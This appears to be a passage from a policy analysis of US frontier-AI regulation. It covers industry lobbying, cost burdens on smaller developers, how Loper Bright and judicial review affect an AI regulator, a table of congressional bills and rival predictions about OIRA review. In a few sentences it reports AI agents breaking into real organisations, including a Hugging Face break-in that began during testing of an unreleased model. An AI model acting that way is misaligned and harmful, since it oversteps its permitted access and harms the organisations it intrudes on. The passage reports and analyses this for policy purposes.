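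There is a precedent for companies wanting a security rule, since the chemical industry asked Congress to restore its programme after the authority lapsed. But those companies had been subject to the rule for sixteen years and knew what it cost. AI developers have so far endorsed ideas and bills rather than a federal rule with a stated cost. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) argues that the industry welcomes only regulation it has designed. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in October called for a "lighter touch regulatory stance" and said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

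The four California bills that OpenAI endorsed in September are a weak test of its commitment, because only one of them, on chatbots used by children, would directly regulate a product like ChatGPT. The others cover AI risk assessors, auditors, and mostly companies that make synthetic DNA, respectively. But OpenAI doesn't only support regulating others, since it has also supported state laws that bind frontier developers.

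Some opponents would object to the rule because the large developers supported it. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that critics close to the White House think such rules protect the big companies' dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only rich, established companies could meet the requirements. Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe is more moderate. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says many of the safety concerns are "very genuinely held", but points out that the companies are also vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

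An agency could partly test the claim about smaller competitors by estimating costs for companies of different sizes, rather than only for the industry as a whole. Suppose ten developers split the $0.5 billion annual cost of the invented testing package equally. Each would pay $50 million, which is 10 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million a year and 0.1 per cent for one earning $50 billion. But if the rule exempted companies with revenue below $500 million, start-ups under that threshold would pay nothing, so the critics' claim is stronger for medium-sized challengers than for new ones.

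Researchers would probably be divided. University researchers who depend on open models might object to AI rules, much as laboratories objected to the controls on *Brucella*. But some of the strongest warnings about AI come from inside the companies that build it. NDTV reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

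### What Loper Bright changes for the courts

From 1984 to 2024, under a doctrine known as Chevron deference, judges accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can take the agency's view into account.

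The case concerned a rule that could make herring boats pay for the government observers they carried. A similar dispute could easily arise over AI, because Amodei wants outside evaluators embedded in AI companies. If Congress required "independent audits" without giving details, a court might not agree that an agency could require a company to let evaluators work there permanently, or to pay them.

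An agency that relied on an older statute would be in a weaker legal position. The Commerce Department based its 2024 reporting proposal on the Defense Production Act of 1950, and a court would now decide, without deferring to the department, whether that Act lets it require quarterly reports on AI training. The Supreme Court also held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, so an AI licensing system based on a Cold War statute would be clearly open to challenge.

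*Loper Bright* did not change how judges review an agency's evidence and reasoning. They still apply the "arbitrary and capricious" test, which the Court said remains deferential. The test would cover the agency's choice of disaster for its break-even calculation, its baseline and its reasons for rejecting a stricter option. If Congress expressly leaves a judgement to the agency, the court checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of that authority and reasoned sensibly.

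The decision can still affect which option an agency chooses, because an option that depends on a broad reading of the statute is now more likely to fail in court. This gives the agency a legal reason to choose a narrower option, even if its net benefits are lower.

### Whether judges would defer to an AI regulator

A court would probably accept benefits described in words if the agency explained why it could not quantify them. In 2013 the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule on collecting data to help prevent financial crises, although the regulator had not quantified that benefit. The court wrote that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable". Cass Sunstein has argued that even a $600 million rule against financial crises should survive without a break-even analysis, though he thought an agency would be wise to include one. Two of the lawyers interviewed in 2024 had the firm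 impression that most challenges concern procedure and other shallow issues rather than the substance of the economics.

*Judicial Review of Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Bull and Ellig, 2017) examined 42 cases in which courts had assessed some part of an agency's analysis. It found that judges can identify serious flaws but do so inconsistently, because the test they apply is vague.

Courts have been less forgiving when an agency ignored costs. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the Environmental Protection Agency because it had treated cost as irrelevant when it decided to regulate power plants' emissions of mercury and other toxic pollutants. A federal district court went further in 2016, when it overturned the Financial Stability Oversight Council's decision to put the insurer MetLife under stricter supervision. It did so because the council, which Congress created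 after the 2008 financial crisis, had refused to consider the cost to MetLife and had not assessed how likely the company was to get into serious financial trouble.

A dispute over frontier AI would resemble the MetLife case more than the body scanner case. The council had a new mandate and was regulating a rich company to prevent a rare disaster. TSA had a long record of screening passengers and paid for nearly all of the scanners itself, and its opponents were non-profit groups. The government later dropped its appeal in MetLife, so the ruling binds no other court. It still shows how a sceptical judge might treat an AI regulator.

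In the scanner case, the judges deferred to TSA on national security. An AI regulator could ask for the same deference on biological weapons or cyberattacks, especially if it relied on intelligence that the companies did not have. It would have a weaker claim to deference on accidents, because developers know more than the government about how their models behave. The Department of Homeland Security would probably get more deference than a new office in the Commerce Department, even for an identical rule.

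For an AI rule, omitting the cost of delayed models may therefore be riskier in court than omitting a figure for disasters prevented. Developers could submit their own estimate of that cost, and the agency would have to respond to it.

Anthropic's draft bill would give judges a different role. As described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could block a model only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The judge would decide whether that particular model was dangerous enough to halt, rather than whether an agency had explained a general rule. That would require much stronger evidence about the model than any agency has needed for a break-even analysis.

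### Congress

Congress would probably pay little attention to the analysis. Cost-benefit analysis played no obvious part when Congress set the form of the chemical plant rule, renewed the programme or let it lapse.

Bills on frontier AI would again settle the main choice in advance. The table shows five proposals described by Crowell & Moring (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026), Broadband Breakfast (*Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026) and Baker Botts.

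| Proposal | Main requirements | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Incident reports, independent audits, continuing safety assessments | Commerce, by emergency order, if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to shut systems down; incident reports within 15 days | Homeland Security, after a reported incident |
| Anthropic's draft | Tests, published safety plans, outside evaluators, incident reports | A federal judge, at Commerce's request, if the risk exceeds $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured |
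| Senate draft | A duty of care for AI companies | The government could block unsafe models |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A pause on advanced development until a federal agency exists | Bars the release of superintelligence |

These proposals range from reporting requirements to a ban. OMB would want an agency to compare such options, but Congress doesn't have to compare them. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what a bill would cost the government and, above a threshold, private companies. It does not estimate how much the bill would reduce risk.

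The details of a bill could also make the agency's later analysis harder. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to issue rules, half the time it had for its chemical plant rules. The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill might not cover a similar incident, because it applies to systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured testing, and the break-in began in a test of an unreleased model. If the agency used the break-in to estimate the bill's benefits, it could be counting harm that the rule would not prevent.

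Anthropic's $1 billion threshold could also mislead if opponents treated it as the loss from a typical disaster. The hypothetical testing package would then have to prevent one such disaster every two years to break even. The threshold is a minimum for action, so it would greatly understate the harm from the worst cases.

None of the mandatory federal proposals had become law by late November (Tam, *United States*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both houses in November and will have a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House. They will still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans, if everyone voted.

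State law is the hardest point to settle. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from imposing several kinds of new duties on developers. One sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since proposed overriding only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-sponsor has not yet agreed, according to Lau and colleagues. This dispute is the most likely reason for Congress to take an interest in the numbers in an agency's analysis. Supporters of a single national standard could cite the agency's estimate of the cost of complying with several states' laws, and the new majority could ask why the agency had rejected a stricter option.

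### Two rival predictions

An analysis without benefit figures might pass because the people judging it already accept the threat, as was largely the case with border security rules after 9/11. There is some evidence of similar acceptance for frontier AI in 2026, since AI agents have broken into real organisations and the leading developers themselves want binding rules. In a November exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. But many of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence of concern about catastrophes.

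The rival prediction is that the same analysis would fail because people dispute the threat and the costs fall on an industry the President favours. Nearly 3,000 people had died before agencies wrote the security rules of the 2000s. By contrast, Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading AI laboratories have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. TSA's programme for large private aircraft shows how effective organised opposition can be when the opponents would pay most of the cost and no attack of the kind the rule addresses has happened recently.

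Each prediction could be right about a different kind of rule. Under the present administration, a cheap reporting rule would probably pass with its benefits described only in words, while a rule that could delay a model's release would probably fail. If Congress ordered the stricter rule by a fixed date, the agency would have to issue it, and OIRA would have much less power to stop it.

OIRA would probably clear any rule the President strongly wanted, so whether a rule passes is not enough to tell the two explanations apart. The observations below would be more useful.

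| Observation | If the threat is accepted | If the threat is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| OIRA's treatment of AI and cyber incident rules with similar analyses | It clears both | It clears the cyber rule and returns the AI rule for lack of benefit figures |
| Changes to the AI rule during OIRA's review | Clearer explanations and small corrections | Fewer duties or fewer companies covered |
| Response of the developers who would pay most | They accept the rule or defend it in court | They lobby against it or sue |
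| A year without a serious incident | Support for the rule holds | Support for the rule fades |

The cyber incident rule could soon provide half of the first comparison, because OIRA's normal review period for it ends in December 2026. CISA treated the benefits much as an AI regulator probably would, but few people dispute that cyberattacks on critical companies are common. If OIRA sent the rule back for lack of benefit figures, neither prediction would explain the decision well, and the quality of the analysis would matter more than the record since 2001 suggests.
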